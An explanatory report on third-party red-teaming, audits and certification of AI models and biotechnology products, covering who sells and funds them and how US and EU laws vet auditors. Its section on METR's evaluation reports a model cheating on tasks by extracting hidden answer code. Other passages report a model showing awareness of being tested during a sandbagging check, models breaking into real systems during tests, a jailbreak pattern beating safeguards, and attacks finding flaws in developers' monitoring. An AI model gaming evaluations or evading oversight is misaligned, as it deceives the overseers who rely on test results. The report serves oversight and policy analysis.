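# Third-party red-teaming and compliance audits in AI and biotechnology: what they can and cannot establish

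## What third-party testing and compliance audits are

In third-party testing and auditing, an outside body examines a product or an organisation, usually for the benefit of people who cannot inspect it themselves. A hospital that buys heart valves cannot repeat the manufacturer's laboratory work, and a bank that builds a service on a large AI model cannot see how the developer trained it. Both have to rely on someone else's checks. Companies in AI and biotechnology therefore hire outside firms to attack their systems, check their conduct against laws and standards, and certify the result, and in parts of biotechnology the law requires them to.

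Medicine came under outside control early, mostly after disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that drug approval before sale became compulsory only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The paper found that outside assessment of the most capable AI models was still voluntary at the end of 2025 and concentrated among a few developers.

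### Who counts as a third party

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, classifies assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment is done by the maker of the thing being assessed, as when an AI company's safety team tests the company's own model. A second-party assessment is done by someone with an interest in using it, as when a drug company inspects the factory that makes its glass vials. A third-party assessment is done by an organisation that is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the thing being assessed.

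Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, regardless of who pays. A certifier paid by the company it audits is a third party if it reaches its own decision, but a consultant who runs the company's internal audit under the company's direction is a first party.

Much academic writing on AI defines "third party" differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, classes anyone under contract to the audited company as a second party and only outsiders with no contract, such as journalists and academics, as third parties. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the same definitions and classes the "big four" accounting firms as second parties. The difference has caused disputes. For example, pymetrics, which sells software for screening job candidates, paid for a study of its own product that several of its employees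 co-authored. When the company marketed the study as a "third-party audit", many members of the conference that had accepted it protested in an open letter.

Developers and certifiers generally use ISO's definition of a third-party audit, which is an examination by an organisation that neither made the thing examined nor belongs to its maker or customer. The company being examined, called the auditee, may well pay for the audit, and only evidence can show whether that payment biases the findings.

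### Attacking, checking, certifying, accrediting

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or do harm, as an adversary would. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, calls it a structured effort to find flaws, often in collaboration with the developer. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, reported one example on its news page, *Updates*, in October 2026. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In biotechnology, a red-teamer might order disguised fragments of a dangerous virus to see whether a DNA manufacturer ships them.

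A compliance auditor gathers evidence and judges how far a company meets a stated law, standard or promise of its own. Examples include comparing a drug factory's batch records with the rules of good manufacturing practice and testing a hiring tool for bias under New York City's 2021 law. Unlike a red-teamer, the auditor needs a list of requirements to start, and the audit covers only what is on that list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, judged in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the New York law was apparently too narrow to have much effect on how employers behave.

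Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. A developer can obtain a certificate that its management of AI meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, and the maker of an implant can obtain one that lets it sell the implant in the European market. Buyers often miss ISO/IEC's caution that such a statement does not, of itself, give any contractual or legal guarantee. The issuer can also suspend or withdraw a certificate.

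Accreditation is the same kind of statement, but about the organization that does the checking. For example, a national accreditation body may confirm that a firm is competent and impartial enough to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, or that a laboratory is fit to test implants for sterility.

A legislature or standards body writes the requirements, an accreditor decides who is qualified to check compliance with them, an auditor examines the auditee, and a customer or regulator reads the result. The accreditor vouches only for the auditor and has not examined the auditee's product.

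The whole chain exists for medical devices, but much of its upper part is missing for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies, acknowledged in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that evaluations of dangerous capabilities lack technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for AI auditors and a separate body to audit the auditors. Some proposals that CDT describes would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that certify models against specific claims or requirements.

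### The outside checks in biotechnology

Four services from biotechnology matter for the comparison with AI. Before a company can sell a pacemaker in the European Union, a notified body must assess the device and the company's quality system. Notified bodies are private organisations that an EU state has authorised for this work.

In the United States, a clinical trial of a new drug generally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants and reads the consent forms. Hospitals and universities run their own boards, and commercial boards do the same work for a fee.

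Factory and laboratory inspections are the most familiar kind of check. Government inspectors visit drug plants and testing laboratories, and drug companies send their own or hired auditors to their suppliers.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who is ordering it. An outsider can examine this screening by reading the company's procedures or by placing a test order.

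### One engagement from start to finish

In June 2026, METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR (2026) openly describes who controlled what. OpenAI had described its side of such arrangements a few months earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

The client first decides what question the outside assessors will address. OpenAI commissions three kinds of outside work: independent evaluations, reviews of its own methods, and sessions in which specialists such as biologists try the model on problems from their field. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, it asked outsiders to review its experiments instead of repeating them, reasoning that few organisations outside the large laboratories could run them. GPT-5.6 Sol got an independent evaluation from METR. One question was whether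 the model reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a standard the client had written itself. METR itself chose to measure capability, which it regards as the more important limit on catastrophic risk for current models, and mostly left aside alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend).

The assessor then signs a contract with the developer. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Under the sample clauses OpenAI released, an assessor may publish for research purposes but must first get written approval of the text. Confidential information includes the unreleased model, all its outputs and the contract's terms. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and states that no payment depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues describe such contracts as bespoke and rarely public, and note that developers can substantially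 influence the timing and scope of the work.

The client also decides how much access the tester gets. METR received the final model and a "railfree" version through an interface, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a technical guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR does not list the weights among the things it received. This was still well beyond black-box access, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators get only black-box access.

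METR did the testing, mainly with a set of software tasks used to estimate a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of human work, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR regarded none of these figures as robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of the Critical threshold, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, its client.

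OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's draft. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it did not change any conclusions or the tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". METR published its summary on 26 June. OpenAI retained the power to decide what to do about the findings, including whether to release the model.

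The auditor and the audited companies can also divide control over what is published. In the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each received a private report and decided which of their confidential facts could be made public. METR controlled the text of the public report, which the companies saw in draft a week before publication but had no right to approve. In exchange, any company could have silently withdrawn before approving the use of its information.

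A notified body's assessment follows similar steps, but different parties make the decisions. EU law determines what must be assessed. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which decides what to sample in the files and the factory. If the notified body refuses to issue a certificate, the device can't go on the market. The public normally sees the certificate but little of the reasoning behind it.

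### Four questions an audit may answer

An outside examiner may be asked for any of four quite different things.

| Question | In AI | In biotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | The developer has a written policy on testing for biological risk | The DNA manufacturer has a written policy on screening orders |
| Do people follow the procedure? | Staff ran the promised tests before release | Staff screened every order and kept the records |
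| Does the product pass a test? | The model refuses a set of dangerous requests | The screening software flags a set of dangerous sequences |
| Is it safe in use? | The released model gives nobody serious help with a weapon | No dangerous DNA reaches a person who would misuse it |

Readers tend to take a "yes" to any of these questions as a "yes" to the last. Financial auditing has the same problem, which Brundage and colleagues call the "expectations gap." The public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but the auditor's mandate is much more limited.

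Safety documentation records what its writers intended. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviewing it reveals little about how a system performs under stress, and that a reviewer without hands-on access cannot match a dedicated attacker in finding new ways into a system. METR did both document review and hands-on testing at Anthropic in March 2026. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR, a staff member also finished three weeks of attacks that month on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which reading the report could not have revealed.

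People can also faithfully follow a procedure that is inadequate. A DNA manufacturer may check every order against its list of dangerous sequences and still ship a dangerous one that isn't on the list. Safeguards on AI models fail in a similar way. OpenAI reports in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a single pattern that drew forbidden cyber content from the model for every malicious query OpenAI had provided.

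The widest gap is between passing a test and being safe in use. A test may measure the wrong thing. The Frontier Model Forum points out that questions about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and miss the ability to make a weapon. A test may also stop too early. OpenAI reports that when the AI Security Institute raised the computing budget in one cyber evaluation tenfold, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget tried. A low score on a small budget would have been a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve.

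A model may also detect that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that its alignment was being tested, against none in the comparison samples. This makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of how it would act outside a test.

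The version tested may also differ from the version on sale. OpenAI (2026) notes that some outside cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capabilities, so the results describe a configuration that the public does not get. Developers also keep changing a model and the software around it after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was right at the time of testing may mislead within days or weeks. An artificial hip changes less, but the conditions in which it is used vary. It can pass a wear test on a machine and still fail early in a patient whose surgeon set the socket at too steep an angle. Finding that out takes records of patient outcomes, which no auditor can have before the first sale.

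## Who sells these services and who pays for them

The sellers range from charities with a few dozen staff to accounting firms with hundreds of thousands, and most of them also sell something other than audits. In biotechnology, the company being examined normally pays. In AI, some of the best-known evaluators rely on donations, and investors have recently put large sums into others.

### Counting the sellers

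*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimates that 524 firms in the UK sell what it calls "AI assurance", which includes consulting, training and software as well as audits. These firms have about 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services).

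Only part of this is third-party auditing. The largest group is 225 AI developers, and another 33 firms adopted AI and do assurance in-house. The rest are 182 diversified firms and 84 specialists. The specialists are mostly small and contribute about £0.36 billion of the value added. DSIT left out charities, universities and research institutes because they don't sell commercially, so a British nonprofit like METR would not appear in the figures.

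Frontier Economics, a consultancy, did the economic analysis. A separate survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries found that 94% were familiar with compliance audits but only 35% with red-teaming.

The number of specialist firms rose from 17 in the government's 2023 AI Sector Study to 84 in a later count, which DSIT takes as a sign of rapid growth. Some of that rise may come from a more thorough search, since the earlier study covered the whole AI sector.

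The forecasts deserve less trust. DSIT expected the market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at the rate of the previous five years. Ten months later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) forecast £18.8 billion for the same year if barriers to AI adoption fall. Both forecasts start from the 2024 figure of £1.01 billion. The roadmap also mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms, presumably because many of the 524 have their headquarters abroad, and says that third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. Newer official figures may come from the AI Sector Study 2026, for which Ipsos UK (2026) was running a survey in the spring.

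Market figures from companies that sell market research are even weaker evidence. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* counts $817 million raised in 33 deals between early 2025 and early 2026, more than half of it by five companies. The total is a poor guide to spending on audits because it includes makers of protective software and the publisher sells a report on this market.

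### Evaluators that live on donations

METR takes no money from AI companies, including for evaluations such as the one of GPT-5.6 Sol. The donors it lists include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also receives government money from the UK's AI Security Institute and from the European AI Office, which has a small contract with it for technical assistance.

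METR appears to have tightened its rule on gifts from AI company employees. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any gift made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It still accepts free use of the companies' models, which it calls "significant free tokens", a payment in kind that a developer could withdraw.

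METR's size is harder to determine. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of grant-seeking charities, lists revenue of $13.6 million and an operating budget of $8.2 million for 2025. Those figures come from a machine-written summary, so they are worth checking against METR's tax filing before relying on them.

Transluce, a non-profit launched in October 2024, builds software for examining how AI models and agents behave. On its fundraising page, it set a target of $11 million for the year and put earned revenue, which it hopes to build into a sustainable business, at about 20% of its funding. Its users include the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the outside examiners METR and Apollo Research, so both groups may rely on the same tool, in which case a blind spot in it would affect both.

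Other non-profits have similar donors. FAR.AI, which does AI safety research, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, with Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the main supporters, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). AVERI, an institute founded by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, campaigns for audits but does not carry them out. It had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Unlike METR, AVERI accepts donations from current non-executive employees of frontier developers. It also has money from the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI and wants someone to check compliance with them.

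AI developers fund some biological testing of AI models indirectly. In late 2023, developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a grant to SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, to evaluate AI agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm. An evaluator paid from a pooled fund depends less on any single developer but still depends on the industry.

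### Firms with investors

In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a non-profit would struggle to meet demand for its evaluations at scale. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round, which pays for a new product that monitors AI coding agents. Apollo plans to sell the product first to companies at the frontier of building or using agents, which probably include the developers whose models it evaluates. As a safeguard, it reserves one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. It will reserve a second such seat if the board grows to six.

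Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and their resistance to them. Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding and "millions in annual revenue", the company's own description, which is too imprecise to show how much it earns. A year later, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) named Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google as its customers. The new round came weeks after Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that customers' models had broken into real computer systems during Irregular's tests. Gilad (2026), in the Hebrew edition of Globes, named Thrive Capital and Greenoaks as the lead investors. Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI, so it would own part of both Irregular and one of Irregular's customers.

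Gray Swan sells both security testing for AI systems and protection against attacks on them. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced a $40 million funding round for the company and claimed more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. More than 15,000 people attack AI models in Gray Swan's public competition, Arena. The company uses the recorded attacks to train Shade, which tests a customer's system automatically, and Cygnal, which blocks attacks on it. Madrona, one of the investors, approvingly describes the product and the laboratory testing as "the same work" in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security*.

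People usually worry that paid auditors will go easy on the client. An auditor that also sells protection has a reason to find faults, especially those its own product fixes. Gray Swan has a further tie to one customer, OpenAI, because its co-founder Zico Kolter joined the board there in 2024.

Much of the investment is going into protection. HiddenLayer raised $100 million to expand its defences for AI systems in use (Arghire, 2026). RunSybil, which mainly does testing, raised $40 million (Goldman, 2026). Its AI agents hack into a client's software to find weaknesses. One of its investors is the Anthology Fund, run by Anthropic and Menlo Ventures.

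### When someone buys the tester

Larger companies have bought several testing firms. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI, F5 acquired CalypsoAI, Zscaler acquired SPLX, and Check Point agreed to buy Lakera. All four targets sold both AI red-teaming and protective software, and all four buyers sell network or computer security. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes a popular tool for red-teaming AI applications. Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026) described that deal as part of a flurry of activity in AI security.

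A bank that hires Lakera to attack its chatbot still gets a third party in ISO's sense, but it should expect Lakera to promote Check Point's other products. Promptfoo is a harder case because, under OpenAI's ownership, its staff would be doing a first-party test when they examined an OpenAI model and testing a competitor's product when they examined one from Anthropic. Its software is open source, so customers can at least read the code and run the tests without the company. A customer who needs an outside tester for several years might reasonably ask for the right to end the contract if the tester's ownership changes.

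### Accountants, bias auditors and compliance software

The big accounting firms sell AI assurance to the kinds of companies whose accounts they audit. ICAEW (2025), the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, noted that firms already offer third-party AI assurance in the UK while people still disagree about what good work looks like. Certification bodies have also entered the market, including BSI, the British standards body, which sells a service that tests algorithms and datasets. In the United States, the defence contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). Fees in this part of the market are mostly negotiated privately. DSIT cites a study by UK regulators in which larger providers tended to offer full audits with tailored advice, while smaller ones tended to offer a lighter review of a company's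 governance.

Bias auditors depend heavily on legislation. New York City requires employers to have a recent bias audit before they use automated software to screen candidates, and either the employer or the software's vendor may commission it. DSIT reports that British buyers increasingly look to the New York law and the EU's AI Act when they choose assurance services.

The compliance software industry is much bigger than any of the AI evaluators. Vanta and its competitors collect the evidence for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over customer data. Their customers are mostly technology companies that need the report to win contracts. *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* (Asplund, 2026) puts annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of subscriptions) at $300 million for Vanta in April 2026, $98 million for Drata in January 2025, and $9 million for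 Oneleet in September 2025. These are a research firm's estimates for private companies, and they exclude audit fees.

Asplund expects ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to become the next large source of business, partly on the assumption that the AI Act would be fully in force by August 2026. But the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Large customers may still ask their suppliers for the certificate, but the legal pressure will come later.

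Sellers also hope that investors and insurers will insist on audits. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* says both already ask for evidence of assurance, though techUK is a trade association for technology companies. Brundage told Kahn only that insurers were moving quickly and might require audits. DSIT found that most current buyers want to protect their reputation.

### The market in biotechnology

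In biotechnology, much of the demand comes from legal requirements. Article 50 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies such as BSI and TÜV SÜD to publish their standard fees, which no law requires of AI evaluators. A manufacturer can't work out its final bill from these lists, because the total depends largely on how many hours the assessors spend on its files and factories.

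Commercial review boards, which charge the company or institution behind a trial, have taken over much of the work of hospital and university boards. Their share of reviews of new-drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Two companies, WCG and Advarra, lead the market, and private equity investors have bought stakes in both.

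Contract research organisations run trials and laboratory studies for drug companies. Their business is far larger than AI testing. IQVIA, one of the biggest, reported revenue of about $15.4 billion for 2024 in its annual filing. Very little of that revenue comes from auditing. A contract research organisation may send monitors to a hospital to compare patients' records with the trial data, but this monitoring is part of running the trial. Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, an audit is a separate and independent activity. Drug companies assign audits to their own quality staff or hire consultants, many of them former inspectors. A consultant's visit to a supplier still counts as a second-party assessment, because the consultant acts for the customer.

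### Too few qualified people

An AI auditor needs to understand machine learning, law and the industry that uses the system. British providers told the UK government that they struggle to find such people, and they mostly train auditors themselves because few courses are useful in practice. PwC also lists a shortage of skilled professionals among the market's problems. Providers have some interest in saying this because a shortage supports their prices and their case for subsidy, and the government has promised £11 million for new assurance methods. But evaluators that charge no fees describe the same problem. Barnes called hiring METR's main constraint and blamed it partly on rapidly rising pay at AI companies.

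Developers therefore compete with their own examiners for staff. Brundage proposes assembling teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity testers, non-profits and universities, so that no single person needs every skill. Staff also move from developers to evaluators, and Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials told her that the field has always been small and close-knit. That makes it hard to find an evaluator who knows the technology well and has no ties to the people who build it.

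In Europe's medical device market, the law has demanded more assessments than the assessors, called notified bodies, could deliver. Stricter rules took effect in 2021, and notified bodies needed more staff with the right clinical and technical training. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's January 2023 proposal to extend the deadlines. The EU then extended the deadline for certifying many older devices under the new rules to the end of 2027 or 2028, so that hospitals would not run short of them.

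## How auditors are vetted

A customer who can't judge a heart valve or an AI model usually can't judge its auditor either, so someone else has to vet the auditors. The rules for vetting cover up to four things: the auditor's competence, its independence from the auditee, its methods, and how it is disciplined for misconduct. European medical device law covers all four in detail, while the 2026 US state laws on AI auditors leave large gaps. Hardly any of these rules involve giving an auditor something faulty to see whether it notices.

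### Accreditation under ISO standards

National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check certifiers against international standards. The standard for certifiers of management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, bars them from selling consultancy on such systems and from letting anyone who did an audit decide whether to issue the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier's people must understand how organisations build and use AI and what can go wrong, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. A certifier can meet these requirements without ever attacking a model. Accreditation shows that the certifier is fit to judge whether a company has a process for managing AI risks and follows it, which is all that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers.

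Accreditors read auditors' CVs, visit the certifier's offices, check a sample of its files and watch its auditors at work on a client's premises. An experienced assessor can see whether an auditor asks sensible questions and follows up odd answers. But the assessor doesn't know what is wrong at the client either, so a fault that both of them miss goes undetected.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires them to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can, usually through proficiency testing. An organiser sends every laboratory the same prepared sample, such as a fluid with a known amount of bacterial contamination, and compares the answers. If a laboratory reports the contaminated fluid as clean, the organiser knows it has given a false pass. Laboratories often know which sample is the test and can take more care with it, which weakens the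 method, but it still measures whether they find what is there. Certifiers of AI management systems have no established equivalent.

### How EU states designate notified bodies

Governments vet notified bodies directly, through a procedure called designation. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a firm that wants to certify devices applies to the authority in its own country. That authority examines the firm together with a team of normally three experts, one representing the European Commission and the others from other member states. Outside experts take part because a certificate from any notified body is valid across the EU, so a lenient authority's mistakes would affect other countries too.

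Someone who reviews a device's technical file must have a relevant degree and four years of professional experience with healthcare products, including two with the kind of technology under review. An auditing body's designation covers only the types of device for which it has shown expertise. The body can't design, sell or advise on the devices it assesses, and its assessors' pay can't depend on the results.

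After designation, the national authority inspects each notified body every year and observes some of its audits at manufacturers' sites. It also reviews again a sample of the technical files that the notified body has approved. This is close to a back-check, because the authority can see what the first reviewer overlooked. It works less well against fraud, since a manufacturer that has faked its file may deceive both reviewers.

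An authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation. In practice it must weigh this against the shortage of notified bodies, because manufacturers whose notified body loses its designation have to join the queue at another.

The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies, but for most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system.

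### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an unlicensed auditor

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, memorandum from the law firm Skadden, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party to audit them every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a general AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

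The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which requires a developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and release a report with each new model. The framework describes how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must address ten subjects, including the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. But the law sets no minimum level of safety, so the auditor mostly compares the company's conduct with its own promises. The audit excludes other duties in the Act, such as reporting incidents within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the whole Act.

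Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever they have published. They may require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. That protects trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to show later what its findings were based on. The law mentions only "materials", so auditors and developers could disagree about whether it covers interviews with staff or tests on the model.

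The report must describe whether the developer has substantially complied. If there were material deviations, it must explain them and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The auditor must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and the kinds of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report.

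Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. The developer keeps the full version while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

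The Act is much vaguer about who may conduct these audits. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who know about frontier model safety. The developer decides whether a candidate qualifies, since no state body licenses or registers auditors. Auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, but few exist for frontier AI. A developer that never has an audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the work badly.

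The independence rule is firmer but narrow. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. This would stop OpenAI from hiring a firm it partly owns, but it would not obviously bar an auditor partly owned by one of OpenAI's outside investors. New York City's law on hiring tools likewise requires auditors to be independent but not licensed.

*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supported the bill, said people broadly expect developers to be able to use the big four accounting firms. He said developers might also turn to members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI. An accounting firm has long experience of examining internal controls but would have to hire or borrow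 people who understand frontier models, while METR has those people but much less practice in auditing compliance.

### California: a register and a voluntary scheme

California, by contrast, vets auditors, at least lightly, but does not require frontier developers to hire one. The law firm Cooley points out that neither California's existing law on frontier models nor New York's requires an independent audit. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two further laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which deal with auditors.

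AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids anyone to offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. Attacking a model at a developer's request, when no state requirement is involved, probably doesn't count as a covered audit.

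To register, an auditor supplies its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims the auditor makes about the accuracy of its methods. The auditor may black out trade secrets. The state publishes all this, along with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. The text does not require officials to check that an auditor is competent before issuing a registration number.

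The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those in Illinois. An auditor must turn down work if any financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count. It also can't audit its own work, so a firm that sold the software protecting a developer's model could not then audit that software. This matters because many testers also sell such software.

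Individual auditors face limits on changing jobs. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if, in the past 12 months, they worked for the auditee with material responsibility for what is being audited. Auditors also may not seek a job with the auditee during the audit, but they can apply as soon as it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from working for the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but the legislature dropped that ban. AI safety is a small field where staff already move between developers and evaluators, so the ban would have closed off some jobs to auditors, but it would also have given them less reason to please a possible employer.

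The auditor gives its report to the auditee, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe the audit's limits, including any gaps in the auditor's access. This disclosure is useful, and Illinois does not explicitly require it. The auditor must also keep the documents supporting its findings for at least ten years.

Discipline starts with complaints, which anyone can file against a registered auditor through the state's website. The auditor can't silence or punish employees who do so. The Government Operations Agency, which runs the register, may investigate. It may remove an auditor that has broken the rules, after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants instead satisfy the rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, and the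 California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The Board can take away an accountant's licence, which is a serious threat, but the licence doesn't show that its holder understands AI.

SB 813 is closer to real vetting, but it is voluntary. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the same agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical expertise and is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result.

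The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds to consider include misrepresentation in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. The working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the technology best, but they work for the companies that the IVOs will assess.

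No developer has to hire an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework". Earlier versions, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave companies a much stronger reason to take part. They first offered a developer a complete defence against certain lawsuits if an approved body had certified its model, and later a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case. That is probably for the best while nobody knows how good the audits will be, since a legal shield would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier.

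The legislature also narrowed the definition of a covered audit. An earlier draft of SB 813 referred to whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The enacted version refers instead to internal controls, so it covers the paperwork and procedures around the system rather than the system itself.

### Virginia and the evaluators' own standards

Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how it might license IVOs. HB 797 assigns the study to the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which must also recommend legislation. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that testified for the California bills and contributed language to the Illinois one, so it has a stake in the idea spreading.

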